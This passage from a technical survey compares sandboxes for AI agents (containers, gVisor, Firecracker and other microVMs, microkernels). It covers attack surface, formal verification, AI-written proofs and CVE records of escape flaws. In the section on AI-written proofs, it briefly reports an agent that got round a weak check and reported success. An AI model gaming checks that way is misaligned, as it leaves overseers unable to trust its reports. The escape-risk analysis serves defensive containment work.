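Biggs and colleagues also assumed that the application protects itself, for example by encrypting everything it stores so that a compromised file system cannot read it. They acknowledged that this is a best case and that most current programs do not do it, but replied that the study measures how much security a microkernel-based system can achieve. However, an agent's sandbox mostly runs ordinary Linux programs, which trust the file system completely.

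The restriction to critical CVEs matters more for agents than for the original study. The scoring system scores flaws higher if an attacker can exploit them remotely. Biggs and colleagues argued that this may over-represent flaws in network code, which would make their results pessimistic because the application needs the network. They saw no reason to expect slightly less severe flaws to be radically different. But code in a sandbox attacks the kernel from inside the machine, and flaws that require local access tend to score below critical. The sample is also concentrated in two years, with 74 of the 115 CVE numbers dating from 2016 or 2017, and some of the flaws concern phone hardware.

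The study gives good reason to expect that separating services would limit the damage from many kernel flaws, but its percentages are a poor estimate of how many sandbox escapes a microkernel would prevent.

### Containers on a real microkernel

*MettEagle* (Miemietz, Reusch and colleagues, 2025) presents a working prototype instead of a hypothetical system. The prototype runs containers on L4Re, an operating system built on an L4-family microkernel. Unlike seL4, this microkernel has no formal proof of correctness.

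A Linux process starts with ambient authority, and a container runtime has to remove most of it with seccomp system call filters, namespaces (which hide parts of the system) and cgroups (which limit resource use). An L4Re process starts with no authority and can use an object only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that permits operations on that object. MettEagle's launcher opens a session with the file or network service, sets limits for the session and passes its capability to the new container. A container without a network capability cannot see the network service, so MettEagle doesn't need a system call filter.

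Miemietz and colleagues counted 89,271 lines in MettEagle's trusted computing base and 2,699,812 in that of a comparable Linux system, about 30 times as many. They counted only kernel source files that were part of the running Linux kernel, so the figure excludes drivers for absent hardware. But 45% of the Linux total is containerd and runC, two programs that manage containers and have many more features than the prototype. The ratio is 36 when only the kernels and Linux's network driver are counted. Seccomp filters rely on a small interpreter inside Linux called BPF. The BPF source directory, which includes some debugging tools, has 50,200 lines, while the whole L4Re kernel has 41,406.

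Their vulnerability study covered 33 Linux CVEs rated high or critical, which makes it more relevant to attacks from inside a container. They judged that MettEagle would fully mitigate 12, partially mitigate 16 and fail to mitigate 5. The 12 include all eight flaws in seccomp and BPF, because MettEagle has neither component. One partially mitigated flaw was in Linux's code for network file systems, where a mistake in handling namespaces corrupted kernel memory. A similar mistake in MettEagle would compromise only the file service, and containers still couldn't read each other's memory. One unmitigated flaw was a memory error in Linux's user namespace code. L4Re could have a similar error in its capability code, and that would compromise the kernel.

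Miemietz and colleagues found these CVEs by searching for seccomp, BPF, namespaces and cgroups, the mechanisms that their design replaces or omits. This choice favours MettEagle, so the 36% that it fully mitigates is not an estimate of the share it would mitigate among Linux kernel flaws in general. As in the earlier study, the people who built the alternative also rated how well it mitigates the flaws.

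MettEagle performed better than the reputation of microkernels would suggest. A single container started in 1 ms, compared with about 70 ms for runC. When 64 started at once, MettEagle took up to 100 ms and runC up to 200 ms. In most tests with Python programs run one at a time, MettEagle was at most 15% slower than runC, and in one it was 10% faster. It was faster than Firecracker, run through the Kata container system, in every test. File operations were its main weakness. A simple query about a file took about 4 microseconds, compared with 0.46 microseconds on Linux. When 16 programs ran at once, file compression and graph processing took one to two times longer than with runC.

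Compatibility is a bigger obstacle for agents. L4Re lacks fork, the usual way for a Unix program to create another process, so Miemietz and colleagues had to omit a video-processing test. The prototype also could not load standard container images. A coding agent needs shells, compilers and package managers written for Linux. Heiser told a reader with similar needs that anyone who wants full Linux compatibility is "stuck with Linux and thousands of vulnerabilities".

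Heiser's 2025 talk describes LionsOS, a system for embedded devices that is built on seL4 and does not have that requirement. Its shared network code has fewer than 1,000 lines, compared with about a million in Linux. In his tests, LionsOS handled network traffic more efficiently than Linux, even though each packet could require 15 switches between processes instead of 2. He attributes this to executing less code. However, LionsOS has a fixed set of components, and his group's general-purpose system was still at an early stage.

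### What formal verification proves

A smaller kernel also makes formal verification more practical. Verifiers write a precise specification of what the code should do, then prove that the code never does anything else. A program called a proof checker confirms each step. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs that someone tries, a proof covers every possible input.

The seL4 proofs show that the kernel's C code matches its specification and that the kernel enforces integrity and confidentiality between processes. The developers extended the proofs to the binary, so users need not trust the compiler to have translated the C correctly. *Isabelle/HOL*, an article about the proof assistant used for seL4, reports that the developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code.

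Every proof rests on assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* notes that mathematics gives no absolute guarantee about the physical world, where a cosmic ray can change a value in memory. The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as described, and an attacker who uses the touchscreen flaw to replace a phone's firmware breaks that assumption. A proof also covers only the properties in its specification, so a kernel can return the correct result every time and still take too long. Miemietz and colleagues cite an attack by Mergendahl and colleagues in which a low-priority process on seL4 delays another by making the kernel's scheduling work take longer.

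Heiser's blog post puts the original verification of seL4 at about 12 person-years. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Atmosphere*, give 11, plus 9 for tools and libraries, which explains why other papers say 20. Heiser adds that the effort grows with the square of the code's size. Taking seL4 as 9,000 lines, this gives

effort in person-years ≈ 12 × (kLOC / 9)².

The 85,000-line VMM assumed in the earlier estimate would take about 1,070 person-years, and the 26 million lines of Linux would take about 100 million person-years. The Linux figure is only a rough illustration, because it extrapolates the rule over a nearly 3,000-fold increase in size. If effort grew only in proportion to size, Linux would still take about 35,000 person-years.

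Because verification effort grows with the square of code size, splitting code into separately verified components also reduces the total effort. Verifying one component of 90,000 lines would take 1,200 person-years, but verifying ten components of 9,000 lines separately would take 120 in total. Separate verification is possible only if something reliable isolates the components from one another, which is the microkernel's role.

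### Verified hypervisors in 2026

KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, depends on too much code to verify in full. Researchers at Columbia University therefore built SeKVM, a version in which a small verified core protects virtual machines' memory and the rest of KVM cannot access that memory directly.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a similar arrangement in its cloud. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small Rust program that sits beneath the company's existing hypervisor and controls the tables that map each virtual machine's memory to physical memory. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, names seL4 and SeKVM as inspirations. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, writes that the remaining hypervisor components must go through the engine's restricted interface and cannot access customers' workloads directly. AWS made the engine generally available in June 2026 on all machines with its Graviton5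 processor. InfoQ (2026) reported that these were the first machines in a major public cloud with formally verified hypervisor isolation in production.

The models and proofs had about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and, according to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, about 330,000 in 2026. The proofs establish that the verified operations follow their specification without memory errors, and that no virtual machine can learn or change another's private data. Mulligan's announcement said that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". In 2026, however, Saidi wrote that the proofs cover only the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and Chong and colleagues listed PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller as future work. Virtual machines use devices and interrupts constantly, so the unverified code may include parts that a hostile guest can influence.

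The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. At general availability, AWS planned to let third parties inspect the code and proofs but had not yet done so.

### Proofs written by AI

The work needed for verification had fallen before AI agents began to write proofs. Chen and colleagues verified Atmosphere, a microkernel with 6,000 lines of Rust, in 1.5 person-years, using a tool that finds much of the proof automatically. The formula based on seL4 would predict about 5.3 person-years. They simplified the task by letting only one processor core at a time run kernel code.

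Early in 2026, language models were still unreliable at formal verification. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. GPT-4 had achieved the best earlier result, 27.06% on a different set of 340 theorems. In both cases people had already chosen and stated the theorems, which is a large part of verification.

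Later projects gave agents much more to do. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The project took 102 days, including building the verification framework, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with about 23 for seL4. A proof checker verifies the proof, so nobody has to read it. The researchers still designed the overall approach and worked closely on the specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

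The xv6 theorem also covers unverified programs in a simple sandbox. Such a program cannot corrupt the kernel and can modify only files already open to it. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not proved that one process cannot observe another's data, a property that seL4's proofs do address. A kernel verified in this way could therefore still leak one agent's secrets to another.

*SafeJIT* (2026) describes a small engine that compiles programs into machine code as they run. Agents wrote all of the code and proofs in four weeks, with one researcher guiding them. For a collection of security programs, *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates that agents reduced the cost of this level of assurance by a factor of 20 to 40. It also reports defects that survived proof, so people still have to decide what the proofs should establish. One program derived cryptographic keys with values in the wrong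 order and still passed every check, because the specification didn't rule out the mistake. In another case, an agent got round a weak check and reported success.

If the quadratic rule still holds, a 30-fold fall in cost lets the same budget cover only about 5.5 times as much code. The 12 person-years that once covered 9,000 lines would now cover about 50,000, which is enough for the L4Re kernel but not for the 85,000-line VMM. Linux would still take more than three million person-years. The rule describes human effort and may not hold for agents, and xv6 and SafeJIT are too small to test whether it does.

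## How much privileged code can each kind of sandbox expose to an agent?

The five sandbox products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured all run on Linux. An agent's data must pass through the host kernel, which has millions of lines of code, to reach a disk. Sandbox designs differ in which programs handle a request before the host kernel does, what privileges those programs have, and how much of the kernel a hostile request can still reach.

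### One file write in four designs

The simplest sandbox is an ordinary process with some of its rights removed. MIT's lecture notes *Containers and virtual machines* (2025) describe two Linux mechanisms for removing them, chroot and seccomp filters. Chroot makes a chosen directory the process's root directory, so the process cannot open files outside it. A seccomp filter restricts the system calls a process can make, and can check a call's arguments as well as its number.

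When a program in such a sandbox writes a file, the processor switches to privileged mode and the host kernel runs the filter, checks permissions, updates the file system and drives the disk. The filter offers little protection against flaws in that code, because it has to allow the call that writes files, which almost every program needs. Filters are more useful for blocking rarely used calls, which MIT's notes describe as more likely to have bugs, but blocking too many calls breaks legitimate programs.

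A container handles the write the same way but uses more kernel code. Its files usually pass through overlayfs, a file system that merges several directories into one and keeps each container's changes in a private layer. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) traced the host kernel while a program in a Docker container opened, read and wrote files. The kernel executed about 1,700 lines of overlayfs and 4,200 lines of ext4, the file system underneath, all with full kernel privileges. RunC, which starts the container, has no part in the write, although it needs extensive authority over the host to set the container up.

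In gVisor, a process called the Sentry handles the system call. It is written in Go, a memory-safe language. In the version that Anjali and colleagues studied, the Sentry implemented 237 of Linux's roughly 350 system calls but could not open files. To open one, it sent a request to a helper process, the Gofer, which called the host kernel. The data then went through overlayfs and ext4, as in a container. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the Sentry controls a process that can make only a few kinds of system call, and needs another flaw to reach the host.

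One request from the agent can cause many requests to the host. *SecQuant*, by Jang, Song and colleagues, reports how many system calls reached the host kernel when a program opened a single file. There were 46 in one of gVisor's modes, 20 of which only coordinated threads, and 25 in Kata, which runs containers inside virtual machines. The agent's program triggers all these calls, but the sandbox's own processes determine most of their details.

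In a microVM, the guest kernel's own file system turns the write into changes to numbered blocks on a virtual disk. KVM passes control to the VMM, Firecracker, which copies the blocks into one large file on the host. The host kernel writes that file to the physical disk without any information about which guest file the agent changed. As MIT's notes explain, a virtual disk is a much simpler boundary than a shared file system. It only has to read and write whole 4 KB blocks, while a file system must handle directories, links, renaming and files of any length.

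Anjali and colleagues saw no overlayfs code run under Firecracker. The host still executed 3,773 lines of ext4 code, only 10% fewer than for a container, because the file that serves as the virtual machine's disk is stored on an ext4 file system.

The four designs also differ in how much kernel data their sandboxes share with one another. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (Anjali and Swift, 2025) ran two copies of a workload on one machine and recorded the kernel locks that both copies acquired. A lock stops two tasks from changing the same data at once, so a lock that both copies acquire usually protects data that both can affect. When the workload created files, two containers shared about 16 locks on average, while two Firecracker microVMs shared fewer than two. During video conversion, containers shared 15, gVisor sandboxes 8 and microVMs about 4.

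The microVMs still shared the lock on the host file system's journal, its record of pending changes. Anjali and Swift were mainly studying how workloads slow each other down. A shared lock isn't a vulnerability, but it shows where a flaw triggered from one sandbox could damage data that another depends on.

### Total size, with the host kernel included

Comparisons of VMMs usually emphasise how small the newer ones are. MIT's notes list 50,000 lines of Rust for Firecracker and 1.4 million lines of C for QEMU, an older and much more general VMM. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov put Firecracker at 85,000 lines, the small VMM libkrun at 72,000 lines of Rust, and runC at 310,000 lines of Go.

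These figures leave out KVM and the rest of the host kernel, which a VMM on Linux needs. Line counts for the kernel vary with what they include. Biggs and colleagues' figure of 26 million lines covers all of Linux's source code, while the running kernel that Miemietz and colleagues measured has about 1.5 million, not counting containerd and runC. Anjali and colleagues' tool for tracing kernel execution could track 806,318 lines in their version of Linux.

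On the 2026 count, QEMU has about 16 times as many lines of code as Firecracker. Adding the 1.5 million lines of a running kernel to each brings the totals to roughly 2.9 million for QEMU and 1.6 million for Firecracker, a difference of less than a factor of two. This comparison mixes systems from different years, but the kernel is so large that a more careful count would hardly change the conclusion.

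KVM is a small part of the kernel by comparison. Anjali and colleagues ran a benchmark that searches for prime numbers and counted the lines the host executed in the directories that hold KVM and related virtualization code. The count was 7,261 under Firecracker and 4,202 under gVisor, which was using KVM to intercept system calls. These are only the lines that one benchmark needed, so KVM as a whole is larger. Its code is risky despite its small size because it runs inside the host kernel and responds directly to the guest, so a single flaw can be enough for an escape. A flaw in Firecracker gives the attacker only the privileges of the Firecracker process.

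Total code size is a misleading way to compare these sandboxes, because some designs add code that an attacker must break through first. The restricted process would rank best by size, since every other design keeps the host kernel and adds code to it. To use invented numbers, suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of finding a usable flaw in the parts of the host kernel that a container exposes. With gVisor, the same attacker might have a 50% chance of finding one in the Sentry, and then a 20% chance of finding one in the host kernel through the few calls the Sentry may make. If the two chances are independent, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time, even though the system has more code.

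Adding up the reachable vulnerabilities in all components treats one flaw in any component as enough to control the host. That is correct for the host kernel beneath a container and for KVM. For the Sentry or a VMM, it is correct only if the process has so much authority that controlling it amounts to controlling the host, which depends on how the operator or the product runs it.

### Which measure ranks the designs correctly?

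Anjali and colleagues measured how much of the host kernel each design uses by running four benchmarks, for the processor, network, memory and files. Each ran for ten minutes as an ordinary process, in a container, in gVisor and in Firecracker. A coverage tool recorded which lines of the kernel's source code ran. They counted a line only if it ran more often than on an idle machine, to exclude background activity. They used versions of gVisor and Firecracker available in early 2020.

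| Design | System calls permitted, of about 350 | Kernel lines executed | Share of the lines tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | All | 63,163 | 7.8% |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 | 9.6% |
| Container | All but 44 | 90,595 | 11.2% |
| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 | 11.3% |

The system calls in the table are those that each design lets reach the host kernel. For Firecracker, these are calls by the VMM, and for gVisor, calls by the Sentry. gVisor's figure rises to 68 if it uses the host's networking code instead of its own.

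The study's best-known conclusion is that gVisor and Firecracker both execute substantially more host kernel code than an ordinary process, although they move a lot of work out of the kernel. The table supports this, but containers also execute far more than an ordinary process, and a container is the more natural baseline for someone choosing a sandbox. Firecracker executed 15% fewer lines than the container over all four benchmarks, and 12% to 31% fewer on each one. Compared with a container, then, the finding that stronger isolation need not mean less kernel code holds for gVisor but not for Firecracker.

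gVisor's total is only 566 lines above the container's, a negligible difference given that the researchers removed 10,000 to 15,000 lines of background activity. However, gVisor also executed 6% to 10% more lines than the container on each separate benchmark, so a small excess is probably real. Even the search for prime numbers, which asks almost nothing of an operating system, executed about 78,000 lines under gVisor. Much of the count must therefore come from running the sandbox itself.

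This is partly because gVisor duplicates work. It handles network connections in its own code, but the host kernel still checks and routes the packets. In the network benchmark, the host executed about 19,000 lines of networking code for gVisor, compared with 20,400 for the container and 12,400 for Firecracker. Isolation features are also kernel code. For example, connecting a container to the network usually takes a virtual bridge that an ordinary process does not need. Many of the extra lines were branches in functions that ordinary processes also use.

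A line of code counts once in this measure no matter how often it runs. In the memory benchmark, the container caused the kernel's main function for mapping memory to run more than a million times. gVisor, which requests memory from the host in 16 MB pieces, caused it to run 5,382 times, and Firecracker 3,741 times. For an attacker, one execution with the right inputs can be enough. gVisor takes away much of the attacker's choice of inputs, since the Sentry makes its own request instead of forwarding the program's.

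Executed code is a poor measure of attack surface on its own, because the benchmarks were harmless programs and a hostile one would try calls and arguments that a normal program never uses. An ordinary process executed the fewest lines in the study, but it could have used any of the 350 system calls. Anjali and colleagues acknowledge that such benchmarks give only a hint about security.

The number of permitted calls better reflects what an attacker could attempt, and it ranks the designs in a different order: Firecracker permits the fewest, followed by gVisor, and the container permits far more. But the count gives every call equal weight, even though some calls do one simple thing and ioctl passes specialised commands to every kind of device driver. It also ignores the limits that Firecracker's filter can place on the arguments of permitted calls.

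These counts also change as the software changes. In 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 55 calls for Firecracker and 84 for gVisor, both over 50% higher than the 2020 figures. Some of the increase may be due to different configurations, because the 2026 Firecracker figure comes from the product E2B.

### Weighting system calls by risk

Jang and colleagues tried to improve on simple counting by weighting each system call according to its use in real attacks. They collected 298 exploit programs for the Linux kernel and worked out which calls each one uses. Frequency alone would be a bad guide, since nearly all programs, including exploits, close files and exit, so they adapted a method that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document. A call gets a high weight if exploits for the same vulnerability consistently use it and other exploits seldom do.

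For a system call s, the weight is

weight(s) = average of (severity / 10) × m / (n + 1) × log₂₉₈(298 / (k + 1)).

The average is over all exploits that use the call. Severity is the published score, from 0 to 10, of the vulnerability that the exploit attacks. There are n exploits for that vulnerability, m of which use the call, and k exploits in the whole collection use it. The logarithm is close to 1 for a rare call and close to 0 for one that nearly every exploit uses.

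The call with the highest weight, 0.44, is capset, which changes a process's special privileges. The formula gives that weight to a call that appears in just one exploit, for a vulnerability of severity 10 (1 × 1/2 × 0.88). That vulnerability has a CVE number from the year 2000. Because the top of the ranking rests on a single old exploit, the weights are more trustworthy when summed over many calls than when used to compare two. The call that closes a file has the lowest of the 185 weights, 0.026, and the call that writes to a file ranks 173rd.

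They then made each of these calls from inside several kinds of sandbox and recorded which reached the host. With runC, 176 of 188 tested calls reached the host kernel in the same or an equivalent form. gVisor passed through 35 or 37 of about 190, depending on how it intercepted calls, and Kata passed through 43 or 44. When the calls were weighted by risk, gVisor and Kata were 4.2 to 7.5 times less exposed than the ordinary container programs.

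The size of gVisor's advantage depends on how much weight indirect calls get. An attacker can cause these calls but cannot easily control them. Most of the 46 host calls that followed from opening one file in gVisor were indirect. Jang and colleagues considered it most reasonable to count indirect calls at a tenth of their normal weight. If they counted in full, gVisor would lose much of its advantage, especially in the mode that intercepts calls through Linux's debugging interface, because that mode generates many of them.

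Kata passed through slightly more kinds of call than gVisor, even though a program in Kata has its own guest kernel. Most of the calls that got through concerned files. Kata's traces include a helper process that gives the virtual machine access to directories on the host, so operations such as renaming a file or creating a directory also happen on the host. The researchers couldn't test Firecracker because the version of Kata they used didn't support it. Firecracker should let fewer of these operations through, since it gives its guest a virtual disk and no shared directories. The attack surface of a virtual machine sandbox can therefore vary considerably depending on whether it shares a disk or a file system with its guest.

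Exposure also changed between versions without any change in design. Between June 2018 and September 2021, the number of calls gVisor passed through in debugging mode rose from 33 to 37. Kata's exposure dropped in one release because its developers upgraded QEMU.

### Five products in their default settings

Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed all five products on one physical server and started each sandbox with its default options. In the table below, the third column gives the number of different system calls that the VMM, Sentry or container process made while a program in the sandbox used a common data-analysis library. The feature column counts kernel features that past attacks have used, and the leak column counts probes that revealed true information about the host.

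| Product | Isolation | Different host calls observed | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 | Hardening layers on by default, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | 41 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | 13 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| microsandbox | libkrun microVM | 25 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Daytona | runC container | 62 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor microVM | 8 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

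Arrakis has the fewest observed host calls but the most reachable features, probably because the two columns describe different kernels. Host calls were counted from outside the sandbox, but the feature probe ran inside it, where a microVM's guest kernel handles requests. The paper attributes E2B's low feature count to Firecracker's 55-call filter. This is doubtful, because the filter restricts the calls the Firecracker process can make to the host, not the requests a guest program can make to the guest kernel. For the three microVM products, the feature counts probably depend more on how each guest kernel is configured than on the VMM.

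Microsandbox and Daytona have equal scores but carry very different risks. An attacker who exploits one of the 11 features in microsandbox may take over the guest kernel but remains inside a virtual machine. In Daytona, the features belong to the host kernel, so exploiting one could let the attacker escape the sandbox.

The leak probe results fit the sandbox designs more closely. Daytona's container revealed the host's processor model, memory size, kernel version and disk serial numbers, among other details, because it reads most of these from the kernel it shares with the host. An attacker can use the kernel version to choose a suitable known flaw, and code in two sandboxes can compare serial numbers to detect that they are on the same machine. gVisor leaked the host's total memory and the product name stored in the host's firmware, which the Sentry had not yet been programmed to replace.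 Daytona's count of ten is approximate because one of its disk results changed between runs, depending on what earlier sandboxes had left attached.

The hardening column covers seven Linux protections that can restrict the process on the host side of the sandbox. They include the seccomp filter, a limit on the number of processes, and user namespaces, which let a process appear to be root inside the sandbox while running as an unprivileged user outside it. The researchers could assess only six, because the seventh, SELinux, does not work alongside the test server's AppArmor, a similar system for restricting programs.

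gVisor's four layers and E2B's two are not directly comparable. The Sentry is an ordinary process, so these protections are the main thing that keeps it from harming the host, whereas for a microVM they are a second barrier behind the hypervisor. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore also counted the layers that an operator could not add without changing the product's source code. There were none for the three microVM products, one for gVisor and five for Daytona. They inferred from configuration options that the remaining layers could be added and did not try them. User namespaces in particular might stop a VMM from using KVM.

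### How single settings change the exposure

Daytona lacks five protections, four of them because the component that starts its containers always sets the "privileged" option. This turns off Docker's standard seccomp filter and AppArmor profile and rules out two other layers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov note that runC itself works with all seven layers. Docker's standard filter is loose, permitting 361 system calls unconditionally in the version they checked, but Daytona's setting removes even that. A container with the standard filter, like those in the 2020 study, would expose less of the same kernel while using the same container software.

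Arrakis has one more reachable feature than microsandbox because its default guest lets an ordinary program open the device file /dev/kvm, the interface for creating virtual machines. The researchers sent it three harmless queries and received real answers, including that a virtual machine could have up to six processors, but they did not try to create one. Running a virtual machine inside another requires additional support from the host's KVM, so this default gives a hostile guest access to more hypervisor code. Removing the device would reduce the count of reachable features from 12 to 11. Arrakis's only leak was the name of the host's processor, which came from a setting that copies the host's processor description into the guest.

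The microVM products differ most importantly in how much an attacker would gain by taking over the VMM. Firecracker's filter covers every thread of its process. In Arrakis, 32 of the 33 Cloud Hypervisor threads have a filter. The main thread does not, so checking only that thread would wrongly suggest that the product has no filter. In microsandbox, none of the 16 threads had a filter, because libkrun leaves such measures to the operator.

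The VMMs in all three products also ran as root on the host, with every special privilege that Linux can grant. Firecracker is designed to run without these privileges. Anjali and colleagues describe a companion program, the jailer, that does the setup that needs high privileges, then gives them up before starting Firecracker. E2B's Firecracker process still had these privileges when Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined it. Its filter limits which system calls an attacker could make, but every call it permits runs with root's authority. In microsandbox, which has no filter, one exploitable flaw in libkrun could be enough to control the host. The VMM then no longer shields the host kernel, and its 72,000 lines add to the code in which a single mistake can allow an escape.

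Such settings are easy to overlook because they are not part of the isolation technology. A buyer who knows only that a product uses microVMs cannot tell whether its VMM has a filter, which account the VMM runs under, or which devices the guest can open.

### Devices and graphics processors

Giving a sandbox access to one more device can add a whole driver to its attack surface. Programs control most devices through ioctl, so permitting that one call may expose any amount of driver code. gVisor limits this exposure by showing only 15 entries in its device directory, while Daytona's container shows 268. Most of Daytona's devices are not usable, however. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could open only four of the 25 they tried, because the kernel's resource controls blocked the rest.

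An agent that trains machine-learning models usually needs a graphics processor (GPU), and Daytona's request format has a field for a GPU quota. In a container, the host kernel's driver handles the program's commands to the GPU. Once an operator grants access, that driver is in the part of the trusted computing base that the agent can attack. The container's other restrictions do not make the driver any smaller. According to MIT's notes, Firecracker avoids this exposure by offering the guest only a network card, a disk, a keyboard and a serial port.

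Biggs and colleagues examined 115 critical Linux flaws. A microkernel would only weakly mitigate 43 of them, and most of those 43 gave control of the graphics processor. That is at least 22 flaws, or about a fifth of those the study could classify, although the share may be quite different for the drivers in a data centre. Still, an operator who adds a graphics processor to a container cannot assume that the container's attack surface stays close to what was measured without one.

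## What do published vulnerability counts show about sandbox software?

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also searched public records for flaws in the five programs that isolate code in the products they tested. They covered the two years to 20 May 2026, using the CVE catalogue, project advisories on GitHub, the Linux kernel's announcement list and other sources. The five programs had 11 CVEs in total, while the Linux kernel, which all five depend on, had about 3,500.

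| Program | Type | CVEs | Escapes or possible escapes | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runC | Container runtime | 4 | 4 | None |
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | 3 | 0 | 2 leaks of host information, 1 gain of privileges inside the sandbox |
| Firecracker | VMM | 2 | 2 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | VMM | 2 | 1 | 1 leak of host information |
| libkrun | VMM | 0 | 0 | None |

A possible escape is a flaw that gives an attacker a foothold on the host side, such as the ability to write outside permitted memory, but for which nobody has published a complete escape.

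### The flaws that recur in each design

To set up a container, runC mounts host directories and special files, making them appear at chosen places in the container's file tree. If a path is changed to refer to something else during this work, runC may use its host privileges to expose or alter the wrong file. Three of the four runC CVEs counted here were published together on 5 November 2025, and all three involved mounts and procfs, the file system Linux uses to present process information and accept some kernel settings. At least three older runC CVEs had similar causes. Of the 16 CVEs in runC's history, 13 allowed an escape, which is unsurprising for a program that works directly on the host.

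gVisor's flaws did less damage. Both leaks came from weak random numbers in its network code, and one of them revealed a local network address and an identifier that lasts until the machine restarts. The third flaw mishandled special privileges attached to program files. gVisor's only recorded escape dates from 2018, when its seccomp filter let through a call that could rename files on the host.

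In the VMMs, the two most serious flaws were memory errors in emulated devices. Firecracker could write outside its allocated memory while handling a guest's changes to a device's settings, and Cloud Hypervisor's virtual disk could use memory that the program had already released. Both VMMs are written in Rust, a memory-safe language, but *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a VMM has to handle raw memory addresses to work with hardware, and Rust does not check that part of the code. The other two flaws involved access to host files rather than memory safety. Firecracker's jailer could overwrite a host file by following a link, and Cloud Hypervisor accepted disk images that referred to other files on the host.

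The 2026 entries are the first escape-class flaws in either VMM in the two-year record. Andronchik and Lokhmakov describe them as the first published, but their history of Firecracker includes a buffer overflow from before 2021 that they label a potential escape. According to MITRE's official entry for the newer memory error, *Out-of-bounds Write in Firecracker virtio-pci Transport* (2026), an attacker needs root privileges in the guest. Running code on the host requires further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel.

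Firecracker had these flaws despite having the tightest seccomp filter of the five products. Andronchik and Lokhmakov suggest that the bugs were in kernel code that the filter still allows, but according to the MITRE entry, the memory error is in Firecracker itself. Even a tight filter does not reduce the number of mistakes in the VMM's own device code.

### Dividing by size

runC has 4 CVEs in 310,000 lines of code, or 0.013 per thousand lines. Firecracker has 2 in 85,000 lines, or 0.024 per thousand, so the smaller program appears to have almost twice the CVE density.

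With one fewer CVE, Firecracker would have the lower CVE density of the two programs. Firecracker has about 22% of their combined code, so if the densities were really equal, each of the six CVEs would have about a 22% chance of being in Firecracker. It would then have two or more of the six about 38% of the time by chance. The comparison depends just as much on the dates, since a two-year window ending in December 2025 would have contained no Firecracker CVEs.

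The six entries also represent fewer than six separate discoveries. People who find one mistake in a piece of code tend to look for similar ones nearby, and the three runC flaws published on the same day had closely related causes. Counting those three flaws as one discovery would reduce runC's total from four to two.

The severity of a single flaw can be uncertain. Cloud Hypervisor's disk-image flaw scores 7.2 out of 10 in GitHub's database and 9.1 in the official CVE record, because the two entries differ on whether an attacker can exploit it over a network. A count of only critical flaws would include or omit it depending on the database used.

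These records show which mistakes to look for in each kind of sandbox, but they can't establish whether a line of code in Firecracker is more or less dangerous than one in runC.

### Zero CVEs and fuzzing

Libkrun has 72,000 lines of code and no published CVEs. If it had as many CVEs per line as runC, it would average 0.93 over two years, with a 39% chance of having none. At Firecracker's rate, the chance of having none would still be 18%. Libkrun could therefore be just as flawed as runC or Firecracker.

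A count of zero can also result from the choice of database. Andronchik and Lokhmakov first queried OSV.dev, a large public collection of vulnerabilities, and got no results for four of the five programs. Three of those four had CVEs in other databases.

How hard people have looked for flaws is more informative than how many they have published. One visible sign of that effort is fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzers run continuously against gVisor and the Linux kernel and report what they find on public dashboards. The runc project has two small fuzzing programs, which depend on an outside service. Firecracker has no public fuzzer of its own, but it has a build option that makes its behaviour repeatable for other people's fuzzers. Libkrun has neither a public fuzzer nor such an option, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov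 found no academic study of it. They consider its remaining flaws unmeasured, which is more accurate than calling it safe or unsafe.

Cloud Hypervisor's source code includes 18 fuzzing programs, one of them for the virtual disk. The project's automatic tests check that these programs compile but never run them. A member of the security team at Qubes OS, an operating system built around virtual machines, found the memory error in the virtual disk during a manual audit. The project might have found it earlier by running the disk fuzzer.

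Amazon, Google and Meta probably also fuzz these programs privately, so the public record gives only a minimum. Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced how five CVEs in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor were discovered and found no sign that a fuzzer had found any of them. This is weak evidence that fuzzing is ineffective, because gVisor's developers usually fix a flaw long before it gets a CVE, and many of the flaws their fuzzer finds may never get one. Even when fuzzing works well, the CVE list can therefore consist mostly of flaws that fuzzers miss.

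### Why the Linux kernel has thousands

The kernel's 3,500 CVEs in 26 million lines give 0.13 per thousand lines, ten times runC's density. Much of this gap may come from a policy change in February 2024, when the kernel project began assigning its own CVE numbers, a job outsiders had done before. Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, often in ways that are not evident when developers fix it. The team is therefore "overly cautious" and assigns a number to any bug fix that it identifies as a potential security issue.

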